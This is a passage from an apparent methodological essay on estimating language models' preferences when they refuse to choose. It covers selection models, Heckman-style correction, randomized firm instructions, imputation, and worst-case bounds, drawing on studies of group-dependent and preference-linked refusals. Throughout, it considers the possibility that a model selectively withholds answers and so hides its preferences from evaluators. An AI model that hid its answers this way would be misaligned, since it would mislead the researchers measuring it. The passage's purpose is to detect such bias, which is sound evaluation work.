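The results also depend on how the researchers numbered the statements. The code y_jk is 1 for the lower-numbered statement and −1 for the other. If the researchers swapped the numbers of two statements, y_jk would change sign for that pair, so β_jk would have to change sign to keep the model the same. But β_j + β_k is the same in either order, so renumbering produces a different model, which can fit the same answers better or worse. Only reversing the whole order leaves the fit unchanged, so the 24 ways to number four statements yield 12 different models. The α terms do not have this problem, because they apply equally to both answers.

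The fitted odds show how much this can matter. For each pair, the table shows which answer was more likely to lead to a refusal.

| Pair | Answer more often withheld | Ratio of refusal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and training positions | Training positions | 13.1 |
| Crime and welfare | Crime | 4.8 |
| Training positions and welfare | Training positions | 9.9 |
| Crime and culture | Culture | 25.3 |
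| Training positions and culture | Culture | 12.3 |
| Welfare and culture | Welfare | 5.2 |

The first five rows suggest that students were most reluctant to choose culture, followed by training positions, crime and welfare. But in the last row, students appear more reluctant to choose welfare than culture.

The contradiction comes from the numbering. Because the model adds the item terms, the first five ratios determine the sixth. If welfare were number 4 and culture number 3, the same five ratios would imply that students withheld *culture* more often, again by a factor of 5.2. Refitting the model would also change the other ratios, so the true effect of the swap is unknown. Still, the direction of Dittrich and Hatzinger's illustrative result may depend on the arbitrary numbering. Crime's lead over welfare could also change, because it depends on the same β terms.

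A better rule would be β_jk = β_j − β_k, which changes sign when j and k swap. Each β_j would then measure how reluctant respondents are to choose item j compared with the other items. The survey data come with the software, so researchers could refit the original model under all 12 numberings and compare the deviances. Anyone adapting the model to language models should use the difference rule, especially since the numbering of hundreds of outcomes is usually arbitrary.

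### Two frequencies and three unknowns

Even with that correction, the data from a single pair are not enough to estimate a selection model's three unknowns: the share of runs in which the language model would have named x if it had never refused, and the refusal probability for each of the two answers. The pair provides only two free frequencies, the share of runs that name x and the share that name y, because the share of refusals is whatever remains.

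Suppose 100 runs give 30 choices for x, 20 for y and 50 refusals. Every row in this table fits those counts perfectly.

| Would have named x | Refuses when answer is x | Refuses when answer is y | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 71% | −0.85 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 57% | 33% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 63% | 0% | 1.39 |

Item terms avoid this problem by sharing parameters across pairs. With n items and every pair asked, there are n(n − 1) free frequencies and at most 3n − 1 parameters: n − 1 utilities, n α terms and n β terms. Three items give six frequencies, too few for eight parameters. Four items give 12 frequencies for 11 parameters. The 8,965 pairs in *Utility Engineering* would give 17,930 frequencies for 1,499 parameters.

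The assumptions behind the item terms can be false even when there are enough frequencies. If the α terms cannot reproduce a pattern in the refusal rates, the β estimates may change to fit it, even when refusal does not depend on the withheld answer. For example, a language model might refuse to compare lives in two countries, but readily compare either with a sum of money. The α terms cannot fit this pattern well, because a high α for lives in one country also predicts many refusals when the alternative is money. The β terms might then fit part of the remaining pattern and shift the utilities. A researcher could add a parameter for comparisons between nationalities, but only after thinking of that explanation.

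### A rival with the same fit

Molenberghs and colleagues proved that every model in which refusing depends on withheld answers has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data exactly as well. To build the counterpart, they split the fitted joint model into three parts: the probability of each pattern of missing answers, the distribution of the observed answers within each pattern, and the distribution of the missing answers given everything observed. Researchers can check only the first two parts against the observed data, so Molenberghs and colleagues keep those and replace the third with the distribution that missing at random requires. The likelihood of the observed data stays the same because the probabilities of the possible missing answers still sum to one.

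The Vienna model thus has a counterpart with the same deviance, 978.7. In this counterpart, a student's chance of refusing a comparison can depend on the student's answers to other comparisons, but not on the withheld answer. For example, students who often chose crime might have refused more questions about culture, whatever they would have answered.

This limits what the significance test shows. The model without β terms assumes that answers are missing completely at random, apart from differences in refusal rates between statements. The test is good evidence against that model, subject to the problems with clustering and numbering. But it does not compare the selection model with every model in which answers are missing *at* random, so concluding that refusals depended on the withheld answers also requires believing the item terms.

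The counterpart is simpler when a language model answers each question in a separate conversation. A refused run contains no other answers, so under missing at random the refusal can depend only on the pair and on recorded features such as the prompt. The counterpart gives each pair its own refusal rate and assumes that the withheld answers split in the same proportions as the stated ones. Dropping the refusals then gives the correct share for every pair. In the table above, this is the row where the model would have named x 60% of the time.

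Molenberghs and colleagues use a survey of 2,074 people in Slovenia, held a month before the 1990 plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, to show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of model. The aim was to estimate the share who would both attend and vote for independence, but many people answered "don't know". Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine reproduced the observed counts exactly but filled in the missing answers very differently. The missing-at-random counterparts of those four models all gave 89.2%.

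In the plebiscite, the share was 88.5%. Keeping only people with complete answers had given 92.8%, while an earlier model in which missingness depended on the missing answers had given 78.2%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for assuming missing at random in the main analysis. That assumption doesn't always justify deletion, since the better estimates here used partial answers that deletion threw away. But this is only one survey, and respondents could have changed their minds before the vote. Researchers who study a language model's refusals have no later vote to check their estimates against.

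### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman's 1979 paper *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* describes a widely used way to correct for selection. The standard application is to wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. Write the wage as

wage = xb + e,

and suppose that a person works if

zg + v > 0.

Here x and z are recorded characteristics, b and g are their effects, and e and v are unrecorded influences that follow a joint normal distribution. If e and v are correlated, workers are not a random sample, and their average wage is

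E(wage | works) = xb + ρσ · φ(zg) / Φ(zg),

where ρ is the correlation between e and v, σ is the standard deviation of e, v has a standard deviation of 1, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. Heckman's method first estimates g from who works, then computes the ratio φ/Φ for each worker and includes it in the wage regression. The coefficient on the ratio estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients are corrected for selection.

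For refusals, the choice between x and y replaces the wage, and answering replaces working. Because both outcomes are binary, researchers usually fit the two equations jointly instead of in two steps. The joint fit suits a Thurstonian model, which already assumes normally distributed utilities. A negative correlation between the two equations' errors would mean that runs that lean toward x are less likely to end in an answer.

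To work reliably, the correction needs a variable in z that affects whether a person works but not the wage that person would earn. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, and the variable serves as an instrument. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the curvature of φ/Φ, which is close to a straight line over much of its range. The correction is then hard to separate from the effects of x, and small departures from normality can change the result. The Vienna model has no such variable and relies on its item terms instead.

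An instrument solves the counting problem within a single pair. Two prompts that differ only in how strongly they discourage refusing give four free frequencies in total. The normal model has four unknowns: the average preference between x and y, the willingness to answer under each prompt, and the correlation. A third prompt adds two frequencies but only one unknown, which leaves one frequency to test the model.

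### Randomized instructions as instruments

Researchers can assign prompts to a language model at random, so that the prompt is unrelated to anything else that varies between runs. But a randomly assigned prompt might still change which option the model prefers, as well as whether it refuses.

Suppose a researcher asks the model to choose between x and y 100 times with a mild instruction to answer and 100 times with a firm one. The mild instruction produces 30 choices of x, 20 of y and 50 refusals, and the firm one produces 60, 28 and 12. If the firm instruction never turns an answer into a refusal and leaves the preference unchanged, the 38 additional answers, 30 for x and 8 for y, replace refusals. Of these answers, 79% favor x, compared with 60% of the answers to the mild instruction, which suggests that the model would mostly have chosen x in the cases where it refused.

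We still have to assume how the 12 remaining refusals would have split. If they split the same way as the released answers, the model would have named x in about 70% of all runs. The normal selection model gives 71%, with a correlation of about −0.39. Dropping the refusals gives 60% under the mild instruction and 68% under the firm one. The evidence in this example is weak, though, because with 100 runs per instruction the 79% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A researcher would need several hundred runs per instruction, or to pool the effect of the instruction over many pairs.

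The wording of the instruction is probably the best candidate for an instrument, because it can change how acceptable refusing is without changing the options. One version could say that the model may decline, and another that it must answer. Changing the wording this way is likely to have a large effect on refusals, since every model in *Mind the Gap* often gave neutral replies when the stated-preference prompt offered them.

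The main concern is that a firm instruction may produce an answer the model would not otherwise have reached. Some models seem to default to one letter when they have no preference. If the answers released by the instruction followed the letter, they would pull the average over both orders toward an even split, and researchers fitting a selection model would mistake this for a property of the withheld answers. Researchers should therefore swap the order of the options under each instruction and check whether the released answers follow the outcome or the letter.

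Output format is another possibility. A model has room to explain why it won't choose if it may write a paragraph, but not if it must fill in a field with one letter. But asking for an explanation can also change the answer, because the model may weigh considerations it would otherwise skip. Changing the field name or option labels is less likely to affect the preference, though it may not affect refusals much either.

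Some software can eliminate refusals by forcing the next token to be "A" or "B". This does not reveal the withheld answers, so it is not the ideal instrument it may appear to be. The software only rescales the probabilities of the two letters, which at temperature 1 gives the same share as dropping the refusals, as explained earlier. The two methods would therefore agree perfectly whether or not the refusals were selective.

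Language is a weaker candidate. Safety training may be less thorough in some languages, which could change the refusal rate, but translation can also change what the options mean or lead the model to draw on different texts about the countries involved. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, which is some evidence against large changes in preference. The correlation over 500 outcomes could still be high, however, if preferences shifted only in the few comparisons that lead to refusals. Language may also have little effect on refusals. In GYROval, explicit refusals were very rare in English and absent in Russian.

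Researchers can partly test whether a prompt affects preferences by using pairs that the model almost never refuses, such as a kayak and a coffee mug. If the firm instruction changes how often the model chooses each item, it affects choice directly. If it doesn't, the instruction is more credible as an instrument, although it could still affect preferences between lives.

The sensitive pairs provide a further check on whether the instruction changes the preference. In the example, the counts allow the share for x to be anywhere from 30% to 80% under the mild instruction and from 60% to 72% under the firm one. These ranges overlap, as they must if the preference is the same under both. If the firm instruction had instead produced 10 choices for x, 80 for y and 10 refusals, the share could be at most 20%, which is below the mild instruction's minimum of 30%, and the researcher would have to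 conclude that the instruction had changed the preference.

### What repeated sampling adds

The Vienna students answered each comparison once. Asking them again with a firmer instruction would have had limited value, since they could remember their first answers. A language model without memory between conversations can compare the same pair thousands of times, with an instruction chosen at random each time. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of the instruction within one model and one pair, without the differences between people that complicate surveys.

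More runs also make each frequency more precise. A refusal rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 runs and about 1 point with 2,000. With that precision, a researcher can better test whether item terms reproduce the refusal rates across pairs, and can also give each pair its own refusal rate under each instruction instead of relying on α_j + α_k.

Repeating the same prompt does not reduce the number of unknowns. A million runs that split into 30% for x, 20% for y and 50% refusals are compatible with the same four rows in the table as 100 runs with the same split. If the model refuses a pair every time under every instruction, there are no answers from which to estimate a preference. At temperature 0, nearly every run gives the same reply, so repeating the question adds almost nothing.

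## Does refusing depend on the answer withheld?

Dropping refusals gives the right share for a pair if the model is equally likely to refuse no matter which option it was about to name. Researchers disagree about whether real models behave this way. There is good evidence that refusals depend on the subject of a question, and some evidence that they depend on how much the model likes the options. Either could be true even if refusals don't depend on which option the model would have named.

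### Refusals that follow the subject

Some models refuse far more often when a prompt mentions one group of people than when it mentions another. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans or North Koreans who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. When asked how it would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. When asked what should be done in cases such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, never refused.

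The second ratio depends on whether the search for refusals matches curly apostrophes. Kashif and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", but their original search missed 20 of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts because those replies used a curly apostrophe. If they had not noticed this, they would have counted 38 refusals against 33, a ratio of only 1.15, and scored the other 20 as ordinary answers.

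Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested more groups. They wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a blog post arguing that some group does not deserve good schools, and filled each with 41 groups. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, none of which is a current model. Among religions, all three refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the fewest. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was other men and women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender (p = 0.087). Only the group changed within a template, so differences in wording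 cannot explain these results.

Both studies show that refusing depends on the content asked about, which is evidence against refusals being missing completely at random. The results are also compatible with refusals being missing at random, because a researcher who fits utilities knows which groups each pair mentions. Neither study can show whether refusing also depends on the withheld answer, because neither asked a model to choose between two options.

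For each prompt in their first set, Kashif and colleagues collected a numerical rating and a written explanation in separate calls, and they looked for refusals only in the explanations. A researcher could use these data to check whether Llama refused most often to explain its ratings when they were hostile. This would still compare different prompts, but it would at least relate refusals to answers.

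In the same study, keeping refusals and treating them as neutral made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. The team used tools that score text for bias. One of these, a word list called Bias-Lexicon, gave the replies about North Koreans 2.16 times the average score of those about Americans when the team left refusals out, and 1.95 times when it included them. The ratio fell because a polite refusal contains few words on the list. Half votes can similarly shrink the gap in utility on the pairs a model is least willing to compare.

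### Refusals that follow the model's preferences

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured both refusals and preferences in five leading models, which they do not name. They used 72 entities of a single undisclosed type. They first asked each model which of two entities has the more positive impact on the world, covering all 2,556 pairs five times. From the answers they computed Elo scores, a chess rating system in which an entity gains points by winning more often than expected. To prevent refusals, they made the model begin its reply with a compliant phrase, a technique called prefilling.

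They then told the model that a user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities the user should donate it to. This time they did not prefill the reply. If the model failed to name exactly one of the two, the software sent the same prompt again, up to 100 times. They used the number of attempts as a measure of refusal, though it also counts some garbled or ambiguous replies. They asked each model about every pair three times in each order, for a total of 15,336 questions per model.

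All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they ranked lower. The rank correlation between an entity's preference rank and its rank by number of attempts was between 0.57 and 0.83. The result held for four of the models when the team left out questions that had used all 100 attempts. The team excluded the fifth, Model D, from this check because 37% of its questions had reached that limit.

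This looks like evidence that refusals hide answers, but we need to look at pairs to check. Slama and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the number of attempts from the two entities' scores and their product. The table below uses their published coefficients to compare three kinds of pair. "Liked" means one standard deviation above the average score and "disliked" means one below. Each figure is the predicted number of attempts minus the prediction for a pair of entities with average scores.

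| Model | Both liked | One liked, one disliked | Both disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| B | −2.7 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| C | −3.3 | −2.8 | +8.9 |
| D | −26.9 | −8.2 | +43.3 |
| E | −9.1 | −6.0 | +21.0 |

The language models refuse most often when they dislike both entities in a pair. Pairs with even one liked entity take fewer attempts than the average pair. If the language models refused out of indifference, as the tie models assume, they would refuse pairs of liked entities as often as pairs of disliked ones.

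The pattern fits the earlier model, which treats declining as a third option and predicts refusals mostly when both outcomes are bad. Under that model, dropping the refusals leaves the utility gap between the two outcomes unchanged, so refusals can depend strongly on a language model's preferences without biasing the utilities.

A model that withholds particular answers could produce much the same pattern. Suppose it is reluctant to recommend entities it dislikes, and withholds its answer 60% of the time when it would choose a disliked entity and 10% of the time when it would choose a liked one. It then refuses 10% of the questions about two liked entities and 60% of those about two disliked ones. If the true utility gap between a liked and a disliked entity is 2, the model would choose the liked one 88% of the time, so it refuses only 16% of the mixed questions. But here dropping the refusals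 raises the fitted gap from 2 to 2.81, because the model gives its answer 90% of the time when it would choose the liked entity and only 40% of the time when it would choose the disliked one.

The refusal counts in the study are therefore compatible with both harmless deletion and a substantial bias. Such a bias would probably stretch the utility scale without changing the order of the entities, since those that lose the most utility are already at the bottom. It would still make exchange rates wrong, by a factor of 2.25 in the example, with utility rising as the logarithm of quantity.

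The models' stated reasons don't show whether refusing depends on the answer withheld either. Slama and colleagues used a language model to sort the refusals by stated reason. Models C, D and E called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of their refusals about the most-liked quarter of entities, but in only 51% to 61% of those about the least-liked quarter, where they more often claimed to be neutral. The stated reason evidently varies with preference, but a model can call a choice personal whether or not it has an answer of its own.

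Preferences also had no consistent effect on refusals in a different task. The team gave the models yes-or-no reading questions and said that a correct answer would win money for one of the entities. Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often for entities it preferred less, Model D for entities it preferred more, and Model E showed no significant relationship. Researchers therefore can't assume that an effect found in one task will have the same direction in another.

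Slama and colleagues note that they found correlations but did not establish causes. Their preference scores also come from prefilled replies, so the study relates refusals to the answers a model gives when prefilled. If prefilling changed those answers, the scores may not reflect the answers the model withheld.

### Asking the question again

Repeating the same prompt until the model answers does not recover the answers withheld by refusing. Each attempt is a fresh draw, and the software keeps the first one that names an option, so the kept answers split as they would if refusals were dropped. Retrying gives every pair the same number of answers, unless the attempts run out, so frequently refused pairs don't lose influence on the fit, but it does not correct for selective refusal.

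To learn about the withheld answers, the researcher has to change something that makes the model more willing to answer. One way is to reply to the refusal in the same conversation and ask the model to pick anyway. This presses the very run that ended in a refusal, but the model can now see that it refused, which may affect what it says next. The other way is to start a new conversation with a firmer prompt. The model then has no refusal to defend, but some of the new runs would have produced an answer under the original prompt too, so the researcher has to subtract them. If the model refused a fraction r of the original runs, x had share s among the kept answers, and x has share p when the firm prompt gets an answer every time, the share of x among the withheld answers is

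q = [ p − (1 − r)s ] / r.

If the model refuses 40% of the time, picks an option in 80% of the answers it does give, and picks that option 68% of the time under the firm prompt, then q, the option's share among the refused questions, is 50%. The questions it answered without pressing account for 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 of the 0.68, so q is (0.68 − 0.48)/0.40. Both methods assume that pressing for an answer changes whether the model answers but not which option it names.

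In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Japanese medical licensing exams, where answers can be marked right or wrong, and re-asked refused questions. To see how much the models used the images in 2,579 questions, they asked each question with its images and again without them. Without the images, OpenAI's GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%, typically with the explanation that the figure was not visible. The measured benefit of the images (accuracy with them minus accuracy without them) depends heavily on how these refusals are handled.

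| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: count them as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Conditional: drop the refused questions | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Imputed: fill in the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

How refusals are handled affects which model seems to benefit more. GPT-5 mini is slightly ahead under the strict rule, but GPT-5 leads by almost five points when the refused questions are dropped.

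To create the imputed version, Xun and colleagues resent 746 refused questions and told the models to give their best guess even without the figure. GPT-5 answered 250 of its 260 questions and got 25.0% of them right. GPT-5 mini answered 475 of 486 and got 24.5% right. Random guessing would score about 20%. A later correction to the parser raised the number of refusals to 289 for GPT-5 and 524 for GPT-5 mini, so the guesses do not cover every refused question.

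When the models were forced to guess on questions they had refused, they did much worse than on the questions they chose to answer. Based on the published figures, GPT-5 was right on about 64% of the questions it chose to answer without images, and GPT-5 mini on about 62%. Dropping the refused questions wrongly treats them as if the models would have done as well on them as on the rest.

But this difference is between questions, not between the possible answers to one question. The models refused questions they could not solve without the figure. The equivalent in a preference study is a model that refuses pairs on which it has no clear preference. Dropping those refusals would make the model look more decisive on average than it is, just as the conditional scores overstate accuracy without images, but it would not necessarily distort the share of choices going to each option in any particular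 pair.

### Filling in the refusals

Researchers can press a model for an answer after it refuses, then use the answers they get to fill in the remaining refusals. Suppose a model chooses x in 48 of 100 runs, chooses y in 12 and refuses in 40. When pressed on those 40, it chooses x in 10, chooses y in 10 and refuses again in 20. If those 20 would have split evenly, as the pressed answers did, x wins 68 of the 100 runs. Its share falls from 80% of the original answers to 68% of all runs, and the Bradley-Terry gap between x and y falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

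Xun and colleagues replaced each model's refusals with a single value, the average accuracy of its forced guesses. This gives a reasonable estimate but makes it look more certain than it is, because the analysis treats the filled-in values as observed answers. In the example, a researcher who treated the 20 filled-in answers this way would report a standard error of 4.7 percentage points for the 68%.

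Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed for surveys, corrects this. The researcher makes many completed copies of the data:

1. Draw a plausible value for the share of x among the withheld answers, allowing for the small number of pressed answers behind it.
2. Use that share to draw an answer at random for each remaining refusal.
3. Fit the utilities to the completed data.
4. Repeat the first three steps M times and average the fitted utilities.

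The variance of each averaged utility is then

W + (1 + 1/M) B,

where W is the average of the ordinary sampling variances and B is the variance of the estimates between copies. B is large when the pressed answers say little about the refusals. The same calculation applied to the share of x in the example raises its standard error from 4.7 to about 5.6 points.

Multiple imputation accounts for having few answers from models pressed after a refusal, but not for the possibility that those answers are wrong. If pressing changes which option the model names, every imputed dataset contains the same error. A model that refuses again when pressed may also have a stronger reason to hide its answer than one that gives in.

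Most pairs will have too few pressed answers to estimate each pair's share separately. Researchers would have to pool answers across pairs, for example by assuming that the log-odds among withheld answers differ from those among kept answers by an amount that depends on the two outcomes. This brings back the item terms of the selection models, but with some direct evidence about the withheld answers.

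### Whether there is an answer to withhold

The forced guesses in JMed48k were only a little more accurate than chance, which suggests that the models had no useful answer to most of the questions they refused. Xun and colleagues conclude that the models correctly declined questions they could not answer. A few guesses may have drawn on some knowledge, since 24.5% accuracy on 475 questions is about two and a half standard errors above the chance rate of 20%, though that rate is approximate.

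Preference questions have no right answers, so researchers can't compare pressed answers with chance in this way. They have to test for consistency instead. For example, they can check whether pressed answers follow the outcome or the letter when the options swap places, and whether the answers stay much the same when the question is reworded.

Slama and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that models have answers to withhold. The rankings they computed from prefilled choices between two entities correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with the rankings the models gave when asked to order 36 entities at once. The preference scores also correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with scores from prefilled donation advice. Arbitrary answers would not agree so well across different questions. But an overall correlation depends mainly on entities far apart in the ranking. It would be almost as high if the models'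 answers about pairs of disliked entities, which they refused most often, were noise.

Other evidence suggests that the answers models give when pressed can be unreliable. In the earlier comparison of stated and revealed values, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B agreed much less when the stated test forced a choice. Slama and colleagues cite *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) for the related finding that behavior in multiple-choice tests does not necessarily carry over to open-ended conversation. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues (2025) found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

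The idea of a withheld answer is also ambiguous. It is the option the model would have named if it had not refused, but that depends on what stops it from refusing. A firm instruction, a prefilled opening and a follow-up question might each produce a different answer, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of these as the answer the model withheld. Some researchers alter the model itself so that it no longer refuses, but the altered model may not choose as the original would have.

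The idea of a withheld answer is most useful when several methods of pressing the model to answer agree. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions about x and y, and three methods give x shares of 71%, 69% and 72% among the withheld answers. A researcher can reasonably treat a share of about 70% as a stable feature of the model. If the shares are instead 71%, 50% and 34%, no single figure describes the withheld answers, and a selection model that estimated one would be misleading however well it fitted the data.

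Even when the share is stable, there may be no definite answer behind a single refused run. At a temperature above zero, the model's reply is partly random, so the same prompt might have led to x on one occasion and y on another. Utilities can still be fitted, because fitting them requires only the share. If the model writes out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning in a refused run may include a leaning toward one option. Researchers could compare those leanings with the answers the model gives when pressed, although written reasoning may not reflect what determines the reply.

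### An experiment that would settle it

The randomized instructions described earlier could show whether refusing depends on the withheld answer, as long as researchers first test them on questions the model answers freely.

Researchers should test the instructions on pairs that the model almost never refuses and on which the more popular option gets less than about 70% of the answers. A firm instruction is unlikely to change a preference that the model states 99% of the time, so a pair like that would make almost any instruction look harmless. For each run, researchers should randomly assign a mild or firm instruction, one of several wordings of it, and the order of the two options. They should discard any firm wording that changes how often the model chooses each option in these pairs.

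They would then use the surviving wordings on pairs that the model often refuses. The three main explanations of refusal predict different results.

| Explanation | Share for x under firmer pressure | Newly released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is unrelated to the answer | Stays the same | Follow the outcome and split like the kept answers |
| The model withholds choices of x | Rises | Follow the outcome and favor x more than the kept answers do |
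| There is no answer to withhold | Moves toward 50% | Follow the letter, split evenly or vary with the wording |

Pairs with kept shares near 50% are less informative because the first and last explanations predict similar shares for them. Swapping the order would still help if the released answers follow the letter more often than the kept ones do.

Testing for this dependence with a single pair takes far more runs than most studies collect. Suppose the model would name x 60% of the time, and under the mild instruction it withholds 60% of its answers for x and 35% of its answers for y. It then refuses half the time, and x makes up 48% of the answers it gives. If the firm instruction cuts both refusal rates to a fifth, x's share rises to about 59%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires about 340 answers, not counting refusals, under each instruction.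 That takes about 680 runs with the mild instruction and 380 with the firm one. Mazeika and colleagues used 20 runs per pair.

Pooling the pairs makes the experiment more affordable. The researcher can fit

log-odds of i over j = u_i − u_j + z(δ_i − δ_j),

where z is 1 under the firm instruction and 0 under the mild one, and δ_k is the change in outcome k's fitted utility when the pressure rises. A further term for each instruction can absorb any preference for the first position. If refusing is unrelated to the answer, all the δ values are equal, provided that a single scale fits the choices. If the model withholds choices of outcome k with probability ρ_k under the mild instruction and never refuses under the firm one, then δ_k = −ln(1 − ρ_k), apart from a constant shared by all outcomes. The estimates would show which outcomes lose utility when researchers drop refusals, and by how much.

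A small study could miss a large bias, so finding no difference would not show that dropping refusals is safe. The researcher should therefore report how large a shift the data can exclude. For example, if utility rises as the logarithm of quantity and the confidence intervals for the differences between the δ values all lie within 0.1 of zero, exchange rates would be off by at most about 10%.

Slama and colleagues already have data that could serve as a first test. They asked for donation advice on all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair with prefilled replies and six times without. Each entity appears in up to 355 answers with prefilling and up to 426 without it. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each set would show whether disliked entities gain utility when the model can't easily refuse. In the example where a model withholds 60% of its choices of disliked entities and 10% of its choices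 of liked ones, the utility gap between the two groups would shrink by 0.81. Comparing the most-liked and least-liked quarters of the entities would probably detect a change that large. However, the team did not assign prefilling at random within a single experiment, and would still need to check how it affects pairs the models answer freely.

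## How far the withheld answers could move the utilities

Few studies will collect enough runs to learn why a model refuses, but they may not need to if no plausible set of withheld answers would change their conclusions. A result may hardly change across 48 variants of the analysis when refusals are as rare as Didenko and colleagues found. If a model refuses often, however, the same replies can support opposite conclusions, so researchers need a way to tell whether the withheld answers could change theirs.

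### The worst case for one pair

Suppose a model chooses x in 40 of 100 runs, chooses y in 20 and refuses in 40. Dropping the refusals gives x a share of 40/60 = 0.67. If the model would have chosen y in every run it refused, x's share of all 100 runs would be 0.40. If it would have chosen x in all of them, x's share would be 0.80. x's Bradley-Terry utility minus y's could therefore be anywhere from −0.41 to 1.39, and these runs aren't enough to tell which outcome the model would choose more often.

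The economist Charles Manski popularized these worst-case bounds. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain their appeal in a paper on survey nonresponse. A single estimate usually requires assumptions about the missing answers that nobody can test, whereas bounds do not. If x has share s among the answers and the model refuses a fraction r of the runs, the share over all runs lies between

(1 − r)s and (1 − r)s + r.

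The width of this range is r, the refusal rate. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* make the same point about houses that never go on the market. Anywhere from none to all of them might have sold, so the range widens with the share of such houses.

The bounds show which outcome leads only if x would still win more than half the runs if every refusal were counted as a choice of y. This requires the refusal rate r to be less than 1 − 1/(2s), where s is x's share of the answers. If x has 67% of the answers, the refusal rate must be below 25%, and if x has 90%, it must be below 44%. If the model refuses half the runs or more, the bounds cannot show which outcome leads, even if every answer favors x.

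Sampling error widens the range further. With 100 runs, adding a 95% margin at each end stretches the range from 0.40–0.80 to about 0.30–0.88. With 20 runs split in the same proportions, the range becomes about 0.19–0.98. More runs shrink this extra width but leave the 0.40–0.80 range unchanged. Researchers with access to a model's logits, the scores behind its next-token probabilities, can avoid the sampling error for a given prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reads the probabilities of the two labels from the logits. If those probabilities are 0.40 and 0.20, the bounds are again 0.40 and 0.80.

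The width of these bounds is informative because it shows how much a precise estimate depends on an assumption about the refusals. The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful, and the survey statistician William Cochran considered them in the 1950s but abandoned them for that reason. The extremes are also hard to believe, because they assume the model would have given the same answer in all 40 refused cases even though its stated answers are mixed.

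A utility model can narrow the bounds. Suppose the same language model never refuses to compare x or y with a third outcome z, and it picks x over z in 73% of runs and y over z in 50%. If one Bradley-Terry scale describes all its choices, x should beat y in 73% of runs, so about 83% of the 40 withheld answers would have to favor x. This estimate depends on there being a single scale, but the evidence for multiple orderings suggests that this assumption often fails.

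### From pairs to a ranking

In a balanced design, where the researcher asks about every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry utilities rank the outcomes by their number of wins. This follows from the likelihood, which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) write out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. At its maximum, as noted earlier, each outcome's observed wins equal its expected wins,

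w_i = n Σ_j 1 / (1 + exp(u_j − u_i)),

where n is the number of runs per pair. If i has a higher utility than k, it has a better chance than k against every other outcome, and a better than even chance against k itself. Its expected wins are therefore higher, and so are its observed wins.

Dropping refusals unbalances the design, because some pairs lose more runs than others. If the researcher instead counts each refusal as a win for one of the two outcomes, each pair has n results again and the rule applies. An outcome's total wins then lie between its observed wins and its observed wins plus its refused comparisons.

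For example, suppose researchers ask a model to compare each pair of four outcomes 100 times. When the choice is between a rescue in country X and the same rescue in country Y, the model refuses 80 times, chooses X 15 times and chooses Y 5 times. It answers every question about the other pairs.

| Outcome | Wins | Refused comparisons | Most wins possible | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue in X | 203 | 80 | 283 | 1 or 2 |
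| Rescue in Y | 188 | 80 | 268 | 1 or 2 |
| A car | 116 | 0 | 116 | 3 |
| A coffee mug | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |

The withheld answers cannot affect the ranks of the car or the mug, but they could put either rescue first. Dropping refusals, counting them as half votes and imputing the modal answer all rank X above Y, so a researcher who tried all three might wrongly conclude that the order was secure. In a longer list, swapping X and Y would barely change a rank correlation, even if they are the outcomes the study is about.

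One outcome certainly ranks above another if its observed wins exceed the other's observed wins plus refusals. Using these totals to bound an outcome's rank among many can give a wider range than necessary, because they can count a refused comparison between two rivals as a win for both. An integer program that assigns each refusal to exactly one side gives the exact range.

The rule that outcomes with more wins get higher utilities is specific to Bradley-Terry. In a Thurstonian fit, a loss to a much weaker outcome lowers an outcome's utility more than a loss to one of similar strength, so two outcomes with equal wins can have different utilities even in a balanced design.

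### Unbalanced designs

*Utility Engineering* never compares most pairs of outcomes, and its algorithm favors pairs whose estimated utilities are close. An outcome chosen in 12 of 20 runs against high-utility alternatives may have a higher utility than one chosen in 18 of 20 against low-utility alternatives. The researcher therefore has to refit the model, rather than just count wins, to see how far the withheld answers could move the utility gap between two outcomes i and j.

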